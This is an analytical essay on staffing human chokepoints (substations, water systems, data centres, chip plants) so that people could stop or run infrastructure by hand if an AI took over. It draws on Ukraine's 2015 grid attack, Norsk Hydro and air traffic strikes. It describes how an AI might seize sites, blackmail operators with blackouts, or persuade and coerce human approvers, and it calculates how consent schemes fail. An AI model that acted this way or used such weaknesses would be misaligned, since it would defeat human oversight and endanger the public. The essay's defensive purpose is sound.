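The sites also vary widely in size. High-voltage transformers make up less than 3 percent of US transformers but carry 60 to 70 percent of the country's electricity, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Physical Security of the U.S. Power Grid* (2015), which puts the number of large transformer substations in the hundreds. Even if there were 1,000 of them, keeping three people on duty at each would take 15,000 workers, compared with 395,000 to keep one person on duty at every substation of any size.

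Water service is just as concentrated in the largest systems. EPA's *Compliance Evaluation of Community Water Systems in the United States* (2024) found that 54 percent of community systems serve 500 people or fewer, while the largest 9 percent serve 79 percent of the population. A system can qualify with as few as 25 year-round residents, and staffing one post there day and night would take five workers, or one for every five residents. Staffing three posts at each of the largest 9 percent, about 4,500 systems, would take roughly 67,000 workers. The country already has about twice that many water and wastewater operators.

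These concentrated sites would be the obvious place to put people if the aim were to protect the public's electricity and water, but an AI doesn't have to supply 79 percent of the population. It could put a data centre in a small town whose water system was too small for the mandate to cover.

Power plants are the clearest case. In March 2026 there were 57 nuclear plants and 219 coal plants, according to EIA's *How many power plants are in the United States?*. These 276 plants are about 2 percent of the country's power plants and have roughly 23 percent of the power industry's capacity, or 292,500 of 1,288,600 megawatts (the dates of the counts differ slightly). A crew mandate that covered only these plants would leave nearly a million megawatts uncovered. Much of that capacity depends on the weather or runs only part of the time, but a chip can use electricity from any generator, so an AI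 could switch to power from plants without crews.

Electricity is therefore the best example for those who argue for broad coverage. Where sites are interchangeable, a mandate has to cover enough of them that the rest could not sustain an AI. In electricity, that probably means most of the larger plants, as well as private generators. It would not mean all 12,538 plants, since an AI would find it hard to seize and defend thousands of small ones scattered over the country.

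If Lee is right about how much the advanced chip industry depends on particular people in Taiwan, an AI that lost access to the plants there could not simply switch to others. Crews at those few sites might therefore limit its growth more than crews at thousands of power plants, though it could still run on the chips it already had until they wore out. Because the plants are in Taiwan, Taiwanese law would have to protect them, and the workers would have to come from a workforce that is already shrinking.

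## Whether people must only stop a system or also run it by hand

One person can cut the power to a data centre by opening a breaker. Keeping a city supplied with electricity without the software that normally runs the grid takes crews at substations, day and night, until people trust the software again. The low estimates of the workforce fit stopping a system, and the high ones come closer to what running it by hand would take. A mandate that only requires people to be able to stop a system needs far fewer workers. But if hospitals, water and payments all depend on that system, the people with the authority to stop it may be too afraid of the consequences to do so.

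### Why nobody might press the switch

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) says an off switch works only if somebody recognises the danger in time, the dangerous activity runs on machines that people can reach, and stopping it does not create a greater hazard. These conditions can all hold for a model running on known hardware, but the third fails first once medicine, finance or logistics rely on the AI. An organisation may then have the legal authority and physical access to intervene but still find it very hard to do so, because it has no other way to get the work done.

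If stopping a system does less harm, its operator can justify stopping it on a weaker suspicion that the AI is hostile. Suppose stopping the system does harm C, leaving a hostile AI in charge does harm L, and the operator thinks the AI is hostile with probability p. Stopping is worthwhile if p × L > C, or p > C ÷ L. If the blackout would do a tenth as much harm as the takeover, the operator should stop the system once p passes 10 percent. If crews could restore most services by hand and reduce the harm of stopping by nine-tenths, the threshold would fall to 1 percent.

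Operators would probably wait to stop a system until they were much surer of an AI takeover than the formula requires, and they would wait longest where stopping hurt the most people. The harm from a takeover is so large that, under the formula, a slight suspicion would justify almost any blackout. But the operator would see the blackout's harm within hours and face an inquiry if the alarm turned out to be false. An AI planning a takeover would also try not to leave clear evidence.

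*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) explains how a society could end up in this position without anyone choosing it. Companies that refuse to rely on AI lose out to companies that do. AI-run operations then set a pace that only more AI can match, and people hand over larger decisions. At the stage the paper calls "irreversible entanglement", essential infrastructure can't be separated from AI without risking collapse, much as the power grid can't be shut off without immense harm. People have also lost the skills they would need to take back control.

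This is a forecast, and the competitive pressure behind it varies. A water company with a local monopoly, for example, won't lose its customers to a faster rival. Still, the first steps are under way. Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a review from Australia's national science agency, find that operators of energy, water, transport, health and financial services increasingly use advanced AI. They list a shortage of skilled staff among what delays recovery when such systems fail, and they treat safe fallback arrangements as a priority.

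People who can run a system by hand also have some protection against blackmail. An AI in charge of the grid could threaten to black out a city if anyone touched its data centres. The threat would be much weaker if crews could turn the power back on within a few hours.

### Ukraine's substations in December 2015

On 23 December 2015, human hackers attacked three regional electricity distributors in Ukraine. According to Idaho National Laboratory's *Precursor Analysis Report* (2022), the hackers opened breakers at more than 50 substations and cut off about 225,000 customers. The companies restored power in six hours by sending engineers to operate the substations manually.

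At one of the companies, operators in the control room saw the cursors on their screens move by themselves and open the breakers. To hinder the response, the hackers also destroyed the devices that carried commands from the control room to the substations, wiped computers, and set backup power supplies to switch off. They flooded one company's call centre with phone calls for three hours.

The operators on duty were not a chokepoint, because they and the hackers gave orders through the same software. The engineers in the field could override that software because they could work the breakers directly. A mandate that put people in front of screens would have the same weakness against an AI, whether their job was to stop the system or to run it.

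The outage was short for most customers. SANS's *Confirmation of a Coordinated Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid*, written by the cybersecurity training organisation's industrial team soon after the attack, reports that the distributor for the Kyiv region lost 30 substations from about 3:30 pm, cutting power to 80,000 customers, and had everyone back by 6:56 pm. E-ISAC and SANS's *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016) rates the effect on the national power system as low, although the companies probably considered it serious.

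Manual operation lasted far longer. More than two months later, the companies still could not operate the substation breakers remotely. Robert M. Lee, who runs the security company Dragos, and Tim Conway of SANS both investigated the attack and write in *Ten Years After Ukraine's Power Grid Cyberattack* that the companies were without their automation for almost a year.

The work was easier than it would be after an AI takeover, partly because the hackers hit only regional distribution, so the power plants and the national transmission grid kept working. SANS also points out that a distribution network will go on delivering power without its control software until something changes its state, such as a breaker opening. Crews had to close the breakers again and then deal with faults as they came up. If an AI had run the power plants too, people would have had to match supply to demand from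 minute to minute, with little idea of what was happening elsewhere on the grid.

The substations also still had manual controls from Soviet times, E&E News reported in 2016. Where a company has removed such controls, no number of workers can run the equipment by hand until somebody reinstalls them.

### How many people the Ukrainian method would take

Crew size has to be estimated. Suppose each of 50 substations needs two people on duty, for safety and because one may have to stay on the phone, which makes 100 posts. In an emergency, two workers could cover each post in 12-hour shifts. Nobody could keep that up for most of a year, so the usual five workers per post is a better estimate for prolonged manual operation.

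The table applies the same ratio to the United States. Assuming each Ukrainian customer was a household or business of about 2.5 people, the attack affected about 560,000 people. The US population of 340 million is about 604 times as large.

| Crew at each substation | Workers for 50 substations | Workers at US scale | Share of US employment |
|---|---|---|---|
| One on duty, two workers per post | 100 | 60,000 | 0.04% |
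| Two on duty, two workers per post | 200 | 121,000 | 0.07% |
| Two on duty, five workers per post | 500 | 302,000 | 0.18% |

The highest figure is nearly 500 times the 630 people needed to staff control rooms like New York's across the country. It's in the same range as the 395,000 workers needed to keep one person at every transmission substation, although the two estimates are calculated differently. An American substation may serve more customers than a Ukrainian one, which would lower the figure. But the estimate covers only one layer of the electricity system and leaves out the power plants, the water supply and everything else an AI might be running.

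Distance would also make manual control harder. Marty Edwards, who then led the US government's response team for attacks on industrial control systems, told E&E News that it is easier for a company with staff in one small region than for one spread across several states. A crew that can drive to three substations in an hour in western Ukraine might reach only one in Montana.

A country could also plan for less than normal service. Scott Aaronson of the Edison Electric Institute, which represents large American utilities, suggested planning for a degraded state that would keep the power running. If crews had to run only a tenth of the substations, chosen because they supply hospitals and waterworks, the number of workers needed would fall from 302,000 to about 30,000. In 2015, three security specialists, Michael Assante, Tim Roxey and Andy Bochman, made a similar proposal to add people and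 non-programmable backup controls to the most vital parts of the grid. One of them recalled a man called Fred who used to sleep at a substation and change its settings when told to.

Cris Thomas, a strategist at the security company Tenable, called pursuing manual operation at the expense of cyberdefence "a step backward" and preferred better patches and more secure code. Those are reasonable defences against hackers, who have to break in, but weaker ones against an AI that the utility itself put in charge of the grid, because the AI would already have permission to give the commands.

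### When a factory goes back to paper

After ransomware locked the files on its computers in March 2019, the Norwegian aluminium company Norsk Hydro switched some production lines to manual operation, but many others stopped. Long-retired employees came back to help run the manual lines. The company refused to pay the ransom. The BBC's *How a ransomware attack cost one firm £45m* (2019) reported that the attack hit 22,000 computers on 170 sites in 40 countries and that the workforce of 35,000 fell back on pen and paper.

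The outcome depended on the kind of work. Hydro's power plants ran normally because their computer systems were separate, and its smelters kept going with more manual work than usual. But a week after the attack, according to Hydro's update, most of the division that presses aluminium into shapes for customers was producing at 70 to 80 percent of its normal rate, and its building systems unit was almost at a standstill. A smelter makes much the same metal every day, while a plant making window frames to order needs to know what each customer wants, and that information was on the locked computers.

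Little of this was due to staff numbers, since Hydro had the same 35,000 people before and after the attack. The company had lost its records, and without them it was much less able to tell those people what to do next. A mandate for manual operation would therefore have to require paper copies or separate computers as well as workers. Hydro also had to call on retired employees who had learned the job before the computers arrived, which it could not have done in another twenty years.

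### Skills that fade without use

*Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, describes this problem in industrial plants and aircraft. Designers automate whatever they can and leave people to watch the machine and take over when it fails. But skills fade without use, so an experienced operator who has spent years watching may run the machine no better than an inexperienced one. Taking over also requires more skill than ordinary running, because something has already gone wrong.

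People who only watch a system are poorly prepared to take it over. Bainbridge cited studies showing that even motivated people can't keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where little happens. Operators also need time to learn what the plant is doing before they can take over. She noted that they would come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it. Someone who had to take control from an AI without warning would not have that time.

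Her paper also anticipates Hydro's difficulty. An automated plant relies on the skills its first supervisors gained when they ran it by hand, and the next generation never acquires those skills. She concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators rarely have to step in.

Later studies support her, with a qualification. Casner and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, put 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator and varied how much automation they could use. The pilots could still scan the instruments and handle the aircraft fairly well, even if they seldom practised. They had more trouble with mental tasks usually left to automation, such as keeping track of their position without a map display or recognising that an instrument had failed.

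Doctors may lose skills within months of starting to use AI. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied colonoscopies at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find growths called adenomas. In examinations done without the AI, doctors found adenomas in 28.4 percent of patients before its introduction and 22.4 percent afterwards. That is a large drop, but the study was observational, so something else may also have changed.

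If grid workers are like the pilots, a crew would probably remember how to close a breaker, but would be more likely to have forgotten which breakers to close first or how to recognize a false reading. A mandate could then fail even with every post filled, because the AI had been making those judgments for the crew.

Lee and Conway attribute the quick recovery in Ukraine largely to operators who still knew how to run the system manually and were used to dealing with lightning strikes and broken equipment. Nobody had planned this practice, and a more reliable grid would have given them less of it.

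A mandate could replace that experience with drills, which take people away from their posts. If workers spent a tenth of their available hours practising manual operation, the staffing factor would rise from five to about 5.6 (5 ÷ 0.9), adding 11 percent to the headcount. If they spent a fifth, it would rise to 6.25, adding 25 percent, and the 302,000 workers in the table would become about 378,000. Requiring manual operation at all has a far larger effect, raising the total from hundreds of people to hundreds of thousands.

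Bainbridge also suggested that operators practise by running the plant by hand for a short part of each shift. This needs hardly any extra staff, but the plant may produce less while they do it. A trained reserve whose members have other jobs would also reduce the number of permanent posts, though their skills would fade too without regular drills.

### When stopping is enough

Supporters of a small workforce can reasonably reply that nobody needs to run a data centre by hand. If the systems that people can stop serve only AI, stopping them won't cut power to hospitals, so the operators have much less reason to hesitate. A handful of people at each site could then be enough, without additional crews for manual operation.

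Hendrycks and colleagues use a similar idea elsewhere in their strategy. They expect rival governments to deter one another from dangerous AI projects by threatening sabotage, and they recommend building AI infrastructure far from population centres so that a data centre can be disabled more easily without hurting people nearby. But a remote data centre can still run a hospital's records or a bank's payments. To ensure that stopping a system does little harm, a law would have to separate computers by what they do as well as by where they are.

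Whether people can just stop a system or must also do its work by hand depends on the facility. A data centre that only trains new models could close for a month with little harm to anyone but its owner. A chip plant making AI processors could also stop without an immediate emergency, provided it didn't make chips for cars and medical equipment on the same lines. A data centre that answers doctors' questions and directs delivery lorries is much harder to switch off. People could therefore stop an AI's growth with fairly little harm, but stopping AI already in use would do more, unless its users had kept another way to work.

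The switch must also cut off everything that keeps the AI running. Disconnecting a site from the public grid does little if the site has its own gas turbines, and even closing the site does little if copies of the AI run elsewhere. Sienicki and Sienicki likewise argue that stopping one part of a distributed system ends the activity only if the other parts depend on it or people can stop them too. The breaker has to work by hand, because an AI that controlled the software could lock people out, as the hackers did in Ukraine.

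Speed is another difficulty. Lee and Conway say that the 2015 attack took 20 people and 45 minutes of manual work, while the malware that the same hackers used a year later could do the equivalent in 45 seconds. An operator who had to notice an attack, understand it and walk to a breaker would be too late. Equipment that shuts down unless a person resets it would not depend on how fast anyone reacts. It is less suitable for a substation than for a data centre used only for training, where a missed reset would merely inconvenience the owner. Even with a daily reset, an AI would have up to 24 hours to act.

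A mandate limited to AI facilities would need few people only if essential services stayed out of the AI's control or enough crews could run them by hand, at least in a degraded state, and this is the hardest condition to meet. If the same AI also runs the grid or the waterworks, it can threaten to stop them when someone tries to shut it down, and the operator again has to decide whether a suspicion about the AI justifies risking a blackout.

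## How many people must be able to refuse

An operator at a chokepoint offers protection only if she can refuse the AI. If the AI can frighten, bribe or deceive her into cooperating, or if her employer can replace her the same day, the chokepoint fails even though the employer still obeys the mandate.

In the debate between Cotra and Lee, Cotra said it mattered a great deal whether an AI needed a million people, 100,000, 10,000 or 1,000, because once the number fell to thousands or hundreds, a few coerced people or willing defectors could make a takeover possible. These figures are for the cooperation requirement, the number of people whose work an AI would need. In some designs, employing more people makes it easier for an AI to find the few helpers it needs, so a mandate should not always employ as many people as possible.

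### Workers with cameras and earpieces

In one version of Cotra's scenario, a thousand people with cameras and earpieces would do unskilled physical work while the AI supplied all the expertise. Lee agreed that something like this could be possible a decade or more before robots could do everything people do at a reasonable cost. But he thought a thousand people would be far too few, and he didn't think people would put up with the arrangement, or at least hoped they wouldn't.

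Lee's hope is weakest for unskilled work. If an experienced chip engineer walks out, the AI may have nobody to replace him, but it can talk almost anyone through an unskilled job over an earpiece. To fill a thousand such jobs in a country with the population of the United States, it would need only one willing resident in 340,000.

A worker with an earpiece may also not know what there is to refuse. In *Liberty by Design*, a short book about democracy in an automated society, Fisher (2025) describes how employees restrain the institutions they work for by quitting, refusing particular orders or telling outsiders what is going on. He is mostly worried about human tyrants who no longer need employees, but the same restraints would apply to an AI that still needed people. His example of refusal is Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who decided in 1983 that a warning of American missiles was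 false. Petrov's job was only to report warnings, and he knew enough about the system to distrust it. A worker whose earpiece tells her to turn a valve and then carry a box next door has much less information for judging her instructions.

*AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, an essay on the blog Cold Takes, lists threats, manipulation, deception and sincere promises of better treatment once the AIs are in charge as ways AIs might win people over. It suggests that AIs might use threats to gain the cooperation of political leaders and chief executives. An operator might then receive a harmful order from her own manager, through the usual channels, with no sign that an AI was behind it.

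### When one site is enough

Suppose a mandate covers 1,000 sites and an AI needs only one of them, perhaps a data centre where it could keep running beyond anyone's reach. Suppose it also has a 1 percent chance of winning over any given person, regardless of what the others do. The 1 percent is invented to illustrate how the design affects the result.

If two people at a site must consent before a step can go ahead, the AI wins both with probability 0.01 × 0.01, or one in 10,000. The chance that all 1,000 sites hold is 0.9999 multiplied by itself 1,000 times, which is about 90.5 percent. The chance that at least one falls is therefore about 9.5 percent. In general, it is

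**1 − (1 − pᵏ)ⁿ**

where p is the chance of winning over one person, k is the number of people who must consent at each site, and n is the number of sites.

| Sites | Consents at each site | People | Chance that at least one site falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 20 | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | over 99.9% |
| 1,000 | 2 | 2,000 | 9.5% |
| 1,500 | 2 | 3,000 | 13.9% |
| 1,000 | 3 | 3,000 | 0.1% |
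| 10,000 | 2 | 20,000 | 63% |

A government that starts with 2,000 people at 1,000 sites can use another 1,000 people in two ways. If it adds a third person at each site, the risk falls to 0.1 percent. If it extends the mandate to 500 more sites, with two people at each, the risk rises to 13.9 percent, because the AI has more pairs it could try to win over. This comparison holds only if the extra sites would otherwise be useless to the AI or wouldn't exist. If unguarded sites could sustain the AI, it wouldn't have to win over anyone. The best case is a step that can happen in very few places, because 20 people at ten sites keep the risk as low as 3,000 people at 1,000 sites.

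The table also understates the risk for a mandate that runs day and night. Each post then has about five employees, and an AI that can choose when to act needs only one shift in which nobody on duty would refuse. With two posts per site and five fixed pairs taking turns, there are 5,000 pairs in total, and the risk rises from 9.5 to 39 percent. If the ten employees rotate so that any two eventually work together, it rises to about 99 percent. With three posts, the risk is 0.5 percent for fixed crews and 34 percent for mixed ones.

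A mandate can avoid much of this without hiring anyone by requiring two successive shifts to approve the same step. With fixed crews of two, the AI would then have to win over four particular people, and the risk across 1,000 sites would fall from 39 percent to about 0.005 percent. The wait of about eight hours is tolerable for releasing a batch of AI chips or opening a new data centre, but too long for balancing a power grid.

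### When the AI needs most of the sites

An AI would need more than one site to keep a national industry running. If it needed more than half of 1,000 sites, and one person at each could refuse, it would win about ten on average, and its chance of winning 501 would be negligible.

Having many sites would protect people even against a much more persuasive AI. If it had a 25 percent chance of winning each site, it would win six or more out of ten about 2 percent of the time. With 1,000 sites, it would win about 250 on average, and its chance of winning a majority would be negligible. But if its chance at each site were 60 percent, adding sites would help the AI. Its chance of winning a majority would rise from 63 percent with ten sites to near certainty with 1,000.

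If an AI needs only one site, the law should require several people at each of a few critical steps, but if it needs most sites, requiring one person at each of many sites does more good. An AI would probably face both situations in turn, since it could survive for a while at one well-supplied site but would need much of an industry to grow.

### When one system talks to everyone

All these figures assume that the AI's chance of persuading one person doesn't depend on whether it has persuaded another. That is unlikely, because people who work together share a manager, a union, a town and a group chat. Suppose the AI still has a 1 percent chance of persuading the first person at each site, but once she agrees, her colleague agrees 30 percent of the time. The AI then has a 0.3 percent chance of persuading both people at a given site, and its chance of succeeding at one or more of the 1,000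 sites rises from 9.5 to 95 percent. Adding a third person at each site, who agrees 30 percent of the time once the other two have, lowers that only to 59 percent.

People at different sites are connected too, because the same AI may be talking to all of them. If an argument works in Ohio, it can use it in Texas a second later. In the extreme case, its approach has a 1 percent chance of persuading everybody and otherwise persuades nobody. Each person's chance of giving in is still 1 percent, but so is the chance that the whole mandate fails, whether it requires two consents per site or thirty. That is better than 9.5 percent, but hiring more people can't improve on it. Having many sites no longer gives protection either, since the AI wins them all at once.

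Scott Sagan's *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) examined a similar problem in nuclear security, where adding guards might make a site less secure. It gave three reasons: one fault can defeat several safeguards at once, guards may leave the checking to one another, and an organisation that feels safer may take more risks. Ghaffarzadegan's *How a System Backfires* (2008) simulated a simple security force as it grew. Shared faults could make the larger force less secure, and guards relying on each other worsened this effect, but overconfidence did not make the larger force less secure than the smaller one.

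Sagan's second reason can be included in the consent arithmetic. If adding a third approver makes all three more careless, so that the AI's chance of getting each one's approval rises from 1 to 5 percent, the risk across 1,000 sites is 11.8 percent, which is higher than with two careful approvers. Bunn replied in *Thinking About How Many Guards Will Do the Job* that such arguments show only that the size of a guard force needs careful thought, and that more guards might still bring a substantial benefit. A third approver likewise helps if she checks the request herself, but may do harm if she signs because two colleagues already have.

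### How well AI talks people round

The best evidence on AI persuasion comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations. In three of them, volunteers rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI without knowing which, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues and had about eight hours of paid preparation. The AI still moved opinions 4.6 points further than the debaters did, and 5.9 points further than professional canvassers did. Among people who had opposed a proposal, 48 percent supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking to a human, depending on the group of persuaders.

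In the fourth experiment, volunteers could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised funds for the charity. Compared with a conversation on a neutral topic, the AI raised the average gift by 21.3 pence and the canvassers raised it by 6.6 pence.

Neither result gives a value for p. Giving up 21 pence is a much smaller step than breaking a safety rule when an operator could lose her job or her freedom for it, and the volunteers had no training in resisting persuasion. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the volunteers again in September 2026, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and they could no longer detect any effect on donations. But an AI in a control room might talk to the same operator every working day for years, and nobody yet knows whether repeated conversations would sustain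 the effect or strengthen it.

The experiments are more informative about independence. The AI was more persuasive than the human persuaders on all ten issues and in 45 of the 49 groups of volunteers, defined by traits such as age and politics. A government therefore couldn't count on a varied workforce to make its operators independent. But these results are averages, so they don't show that one message would persuade everyone at once, and the AI's lead was somewhat smaller among people who already knew more about the issue.

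The AI's lead seems to come from volume. It wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 in about a minute and a half. When the researchers held it to human length and speed, it only tied with debaters who had practised against it. False claims also persuaded the volunteers about as well as true ones. A mandate could therefore limit the AI to sending operators short, slow messages in a fixed format, and give operators time to check claims with someone outside the room. Even then, the AI might be as persuasive as a well-coached debating champion.

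### Ten absent controllers and 11,400 strikers

Refusals by American air traffic controllers have had very different results. On 25 January 2019, the 35th day of a government shutdown, ten controllers who had missed a second full paycheck called in sick, six at a centre in Virginia and four at one in Florida (CNN 2019). The six were nearly half of the 13 due on shift at the Virginia centre (Theodorou 2019, ABC News). The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which employs the controllers, stopped flights into LaGuardia in New York, although LaGuardia itself had enough staff. Hours later President Trump agreed to reopen the government.

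Ten people out of a national workforce of thousands stopped traffic at a major airport, and nobody has alleged that they coordinated their absence. The FAA had nobody to send in because controllers are highly trained and staffing was at a 30-year low. But the full stop lasted only about 40 minutes before flights resumed with delays, NBC New York reported. Airport security staff were also staying home, which added to the pressure on the president, and Michigan Public (2025) notes that the effect of the controllers' absences on the deal remains open to interpretation.

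The strike of August 1981 was far larger and achieved much less. About 11,400 of the 17,272 controllers walked out, according to NTSB's *Air Traffic Control System*, an investigation by the federal transport safety board. With two-thirds of its controllers gone, the system could still handle between 75 and 83 percent of the airline traffic scheduled before the strike. The investigators concluded that the FAA had done this without compromising any basic procedures. According to Time's *The Skies Grow Friendlier*, 3,000 supervisors, 5,000 controllers who hadn't joined the strike and 900 people from the military kept the system going.

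President Reagan gave the strikers two days to return, and the government fired those who stayed out. GAO's *FAA Staffing* (1986), a survey by the congressional auditor, found that 70 percent of the fired controllers it reached were earning less than they would have in their old jobs. More than 90 percent wanted to come back, but about 60 percent of the people then doing the work opposed rehiring any of them. This gives little support to Lee's hope that people would join together in refusing to serve an AI. Many people kept working in 1981, although the strike was about the controllers' own employment, not anything like a takeover.

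Preparation explains much of the difference. In 1981 the FAA had a contingency plan that cut airline schedules to match its remaining staff, while in 2019 it had at most a few hours' notice. An AI planning a takeover would have time to prepare, and it would need much less than 80 percent of normal service. During the 2025 government shutdown, the control tower at Hollywood Burbank Airport had no controllers for several hours, but a nearby facility helped handle the traffic, according to Axios' *How air traffic controllers could help end the shutdown* (2025). The shutdown lasted 43 days, according to NPR's *Air traffic controllers promised fast shutdown pay* (2025).

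A walkout stops a system only when too few willing people remain to run it. A bigger staff can therefore also weaken a mandate. If five people share a post and an AI could keep it staffed with two working 12-hour shifts, four of the five have to refuse before the post is ever empty. But if the equipment needs separate approval from three people, any one of them can stop it. A mandate that relies on refusal should therefore specify how many people must approve a step, as well as how many an employer must hire.

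### What the power to refuse adds to the headcount

Requiring an extra approval takes few workers if the number of sites is limited. Keeping a third person on duty day and night at each of 1,000 sites would take 5,000 workers, or 0.003 percent of US employment. If the approvals could wait for office hours, 1,200 workers would be enough. Staffing the same extra position at every transmission substation would take hundreds of thousands, so requiring several approvals makes it more important to choose the steps carefully.

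If everyone must agree, an AI could cause a blackout by persuading just one person to refuse a legitimate step. The law could instead require any three approvals out of five, so that blocking a step would take three people. If each person had a 1 percent chance of wrongly approving, the risk across 1,000 sites would be about 1 percent, ten times the risk with three unanimous approvers. Keeping five approvers on duty around the clock at each site would take 25,000 workers, or only 0.015 percent of US employment.

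The approvers should also work for different employers, so that one coerced manager can't instruct them all. The internet already has an arrangement like this for the master key that helps computers check that website addresses are genuine. Using that key requires cards kept in safe deposit boxes, each of which takes two physical keys to open. IANA, which manages the internet's root directory, keeps one, and a volunteer unaffiliated with IANA or the two organisations that work with it keeps the other, according to APNIC's *DNS security and key ceremonies* (2021). The volunteers also watch the procedure and check the seals and serial numbers, as one of them describes in APNIC's *Signing the root in public* (2025).

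The designers of that system divided the roles so that conspirators would have less than a one-in-a-million chance of compromising the key, assuming that 5 percent of participants were dishonest (Internet Society, 2015). A fixed group of five people would meet that standard if all five had to collude and each person's honesty were independent of the others' (0.05⁵ is about one in 3.2 million). The system needs so few people because the master key only approves other keys, which computers then use every day without a ceremony. A mandate could copy this for rare decisions, such as commissioning a data centre, but not for work that needs a human decision every few minutes.

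Rotation is harder to get right. Moving people between sites gives an AI less time to work on each person, breaks up crews who would follow each other's lead, and lets new people see what the last crew did. But as the roster arithmetic shows, constant mixing also makes two compromised people more likely to share a shift eventually. Rotation is safer when a step needs approval from more than one shift, or when the AI would have to keep control of the site for months. It also takes training, which adds to the headcount just as drills do. If people spent a tenth of their working time learning new sites, a mandate for 5,000 workers would need about 5,600.

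Legal protection adds few posts, but the other posts depend on it. US federal law forbids government employees to strike, and the air traffic controllers who struck in 1981 lost their careers. In December 2010, Spain put its controllers under military law to end a dispute that had closed its airspace. Governments have good reasons to keep planes flying, but an operator who expects to lose her job or face a military court will hesitate to refuse an order on a suspicion. A mandate would need to protect her pay and licence while an independent body examined her reasons.

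When a worker refuses, the law would also have to stop her employer from finding someone else who will comply. After the 1981 US air traffic controllers' strike, new controllers took about three years on average to become fully qualified, so a site needs trained reserves to cover illness and suspensions. Those reserves could also replace anyone who refused. The law could let them take over her ordinary shifts but keep the disputed step blocked until an independent body had ruled on it.

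## Whether population decline would leave the posts unfilled

The demographic objection holds only if the workforce shrinks and employers can't move people into the reserved posts from other jobs. South Korea's army, American nursing homes and the ships that supply the US Navy have all had trouble finding enough people. Population decline explains much of the shortage only in South Korea, and even there the rules on who must serve, and for how long, matter about as much as the birth rate.

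### How fast workforces are shrinking

The American workforce is still growing, though slowly. The Bureau of Labor Statistics projects that employment will rise by 3.5 percent between 2025 and 2035, or about 0.3 percent a year, after rising 10.9 percent in the previous decade. Ageing accounts for part of the slowdown. The Bureau expects the share of people aged 16 and over who work or look for work to fall from 62.6 percent in 2024 to 61.1 percent in 2034, according to Indeed Hiring Lab, the jobs website's research arm. The country would then have about 4.3 million fewer workers than if that share had held steady, but no fewer than it has today. The labour force aged 16 to 24 would shrink by 10 percent, while the groups aged 25 to 54 and 55 or older would each grow by 5 percent.

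*The U.S.-Born labor force will shrink over the next decade*, a brief by Bivens for the Economic Policy Institute, argues that even ambitious policies to draw more residents into work would barely change the labor force trend, and that only more immigration could restore past growth. The participation figures assume 2024 policies and leave out any later change in immigration. A long period of low immigration might therefore turn slow growth into decline.

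The decline has already begun in East Asia. The table converts the population forecasts for Japan and South Korea to annual rates, assuming Japan's present population is about 123 million. It also includes South Korean men aged 20, who supply most of the army's conscripts, using figures from Kim's *South Korea's military has shrunk by 20% in six years* (2025) and The Korea Times' *Should women serve?* (2026).

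| Group | Period | Total change | Change per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| US employment | 2025–2035 | +3.5% | +0.3% |
| US participation rate | 2024–2034 | −2.4% (62.6% to 61.1%) | −0.2% |
| Japan's population | 2025–2040 | about −9% | about −0.6% |
| South Korea's population | 2020–2072 | −30% | −0.7% |
| South Korean men aged 20 | 2019–2025 | −31% (332,000 to 230,000) | −5.9% |
| South Korean men aged 20 | 2025–2035 | −1% (230,000 to 228,000) | −0.1% |
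| South Korean men aged 20 | 2035–2043 | −47% (228,000 to 120,000) | −7.7% |

A fixed number of posts takes a larger share of a smaller workforce, but the effect of decline is modest. If South Korea's workforce fell by 30 percent, a mandate that needs 1 percent of workers today would need 1.43 percent (1 ÷ 0.7). The workforce will probably fall faster than the population, because a growing share of Koreans will have retired. Even if the workforce halved, the mandate's share would only double, whereas requiring three people on duty at each site instead of one would triple it immediately.

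Ageing also increases the demand for workers. The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects private health care and social assistance to add over 2.2 million American jobs by 2035, about 37 percent of the new jobs it projects, with the ageing population a major cause. Filling a mandate for another 2.6 million people, the highest estimate for crews at every plant, port and depot, would mean competing with hospitals and care homes for workers, though a mandate for a few thousand would hardly affect that competition.

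### South Korea's shrinking army

South Korea's armed forces come closest to the situation the demographic objection describes. Kim reported that they shrank from about 563,000 people in 2019 to 450,000 in 2025, and the defence ministry considered itself 50,000 troops short.

The 450,000 troops are still about 0.87 percent of the population. The same share of Americans would be nearly 3 million people, more than the 2.6 million in the highest estimate of a broad mandate. A country with one of the world's lowest birth rates can therefore fill that many posts relative to its size, but it does so by conscripting young men, which would be much harder to justify for watching substations.

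The army depends on a small part of the population. Able-bodied men must serve, while women can only volunteer, as officers or noncommissioned officers (the sergeants who rank between conscripts and officers). The number of conscripts in uniform is roughly the number of men who turn 20 each year, multiplied by the share who serve in the regular forces and by their length of service in years. About 80 percent serve in the regular forces, according to The Korea Times' *'Fundamental' overhaul of military service system vital for nat'l security* (2026), and most serve for 18 months. That gives 276,000 conscripts from 230,000 men a year (230,000 × 0.8 × 1.5), and 144,000 from the 120,000 men projected for 2043.

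Changing the conscription rules could offset the whole fall in conscripts. Returning to the 36 months that able-bodied men served in 1953 would give 288,000 conscripts in 2043, and conscripting women on the same terms as men would give about as many. In an August 2026 poll by the Reform Institute, six in ten South Koreans supported compulsory service for women, but the head of the conscription agency told legislators in October that the government was not considering it.

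Turnover makes the shortage worse. An army of 270,000 conscripts who each leave after 18 months needs 180,000 new ones every year. If the same 270,000 posts were careers lasting 30 years, it would need only 9,000 recruits a year. That would be less than 4 percent of the people turning 20 in 2043, assuming about as many women as men reach that age. The defence ministry is moving in this direction, with plans to raise the share of officers and noncommissioned officers from 40 to 63 percent by 2040, according to The Korea Herald's *Defense Ministry seeks to fill 60% of ranks with career soldiers*.

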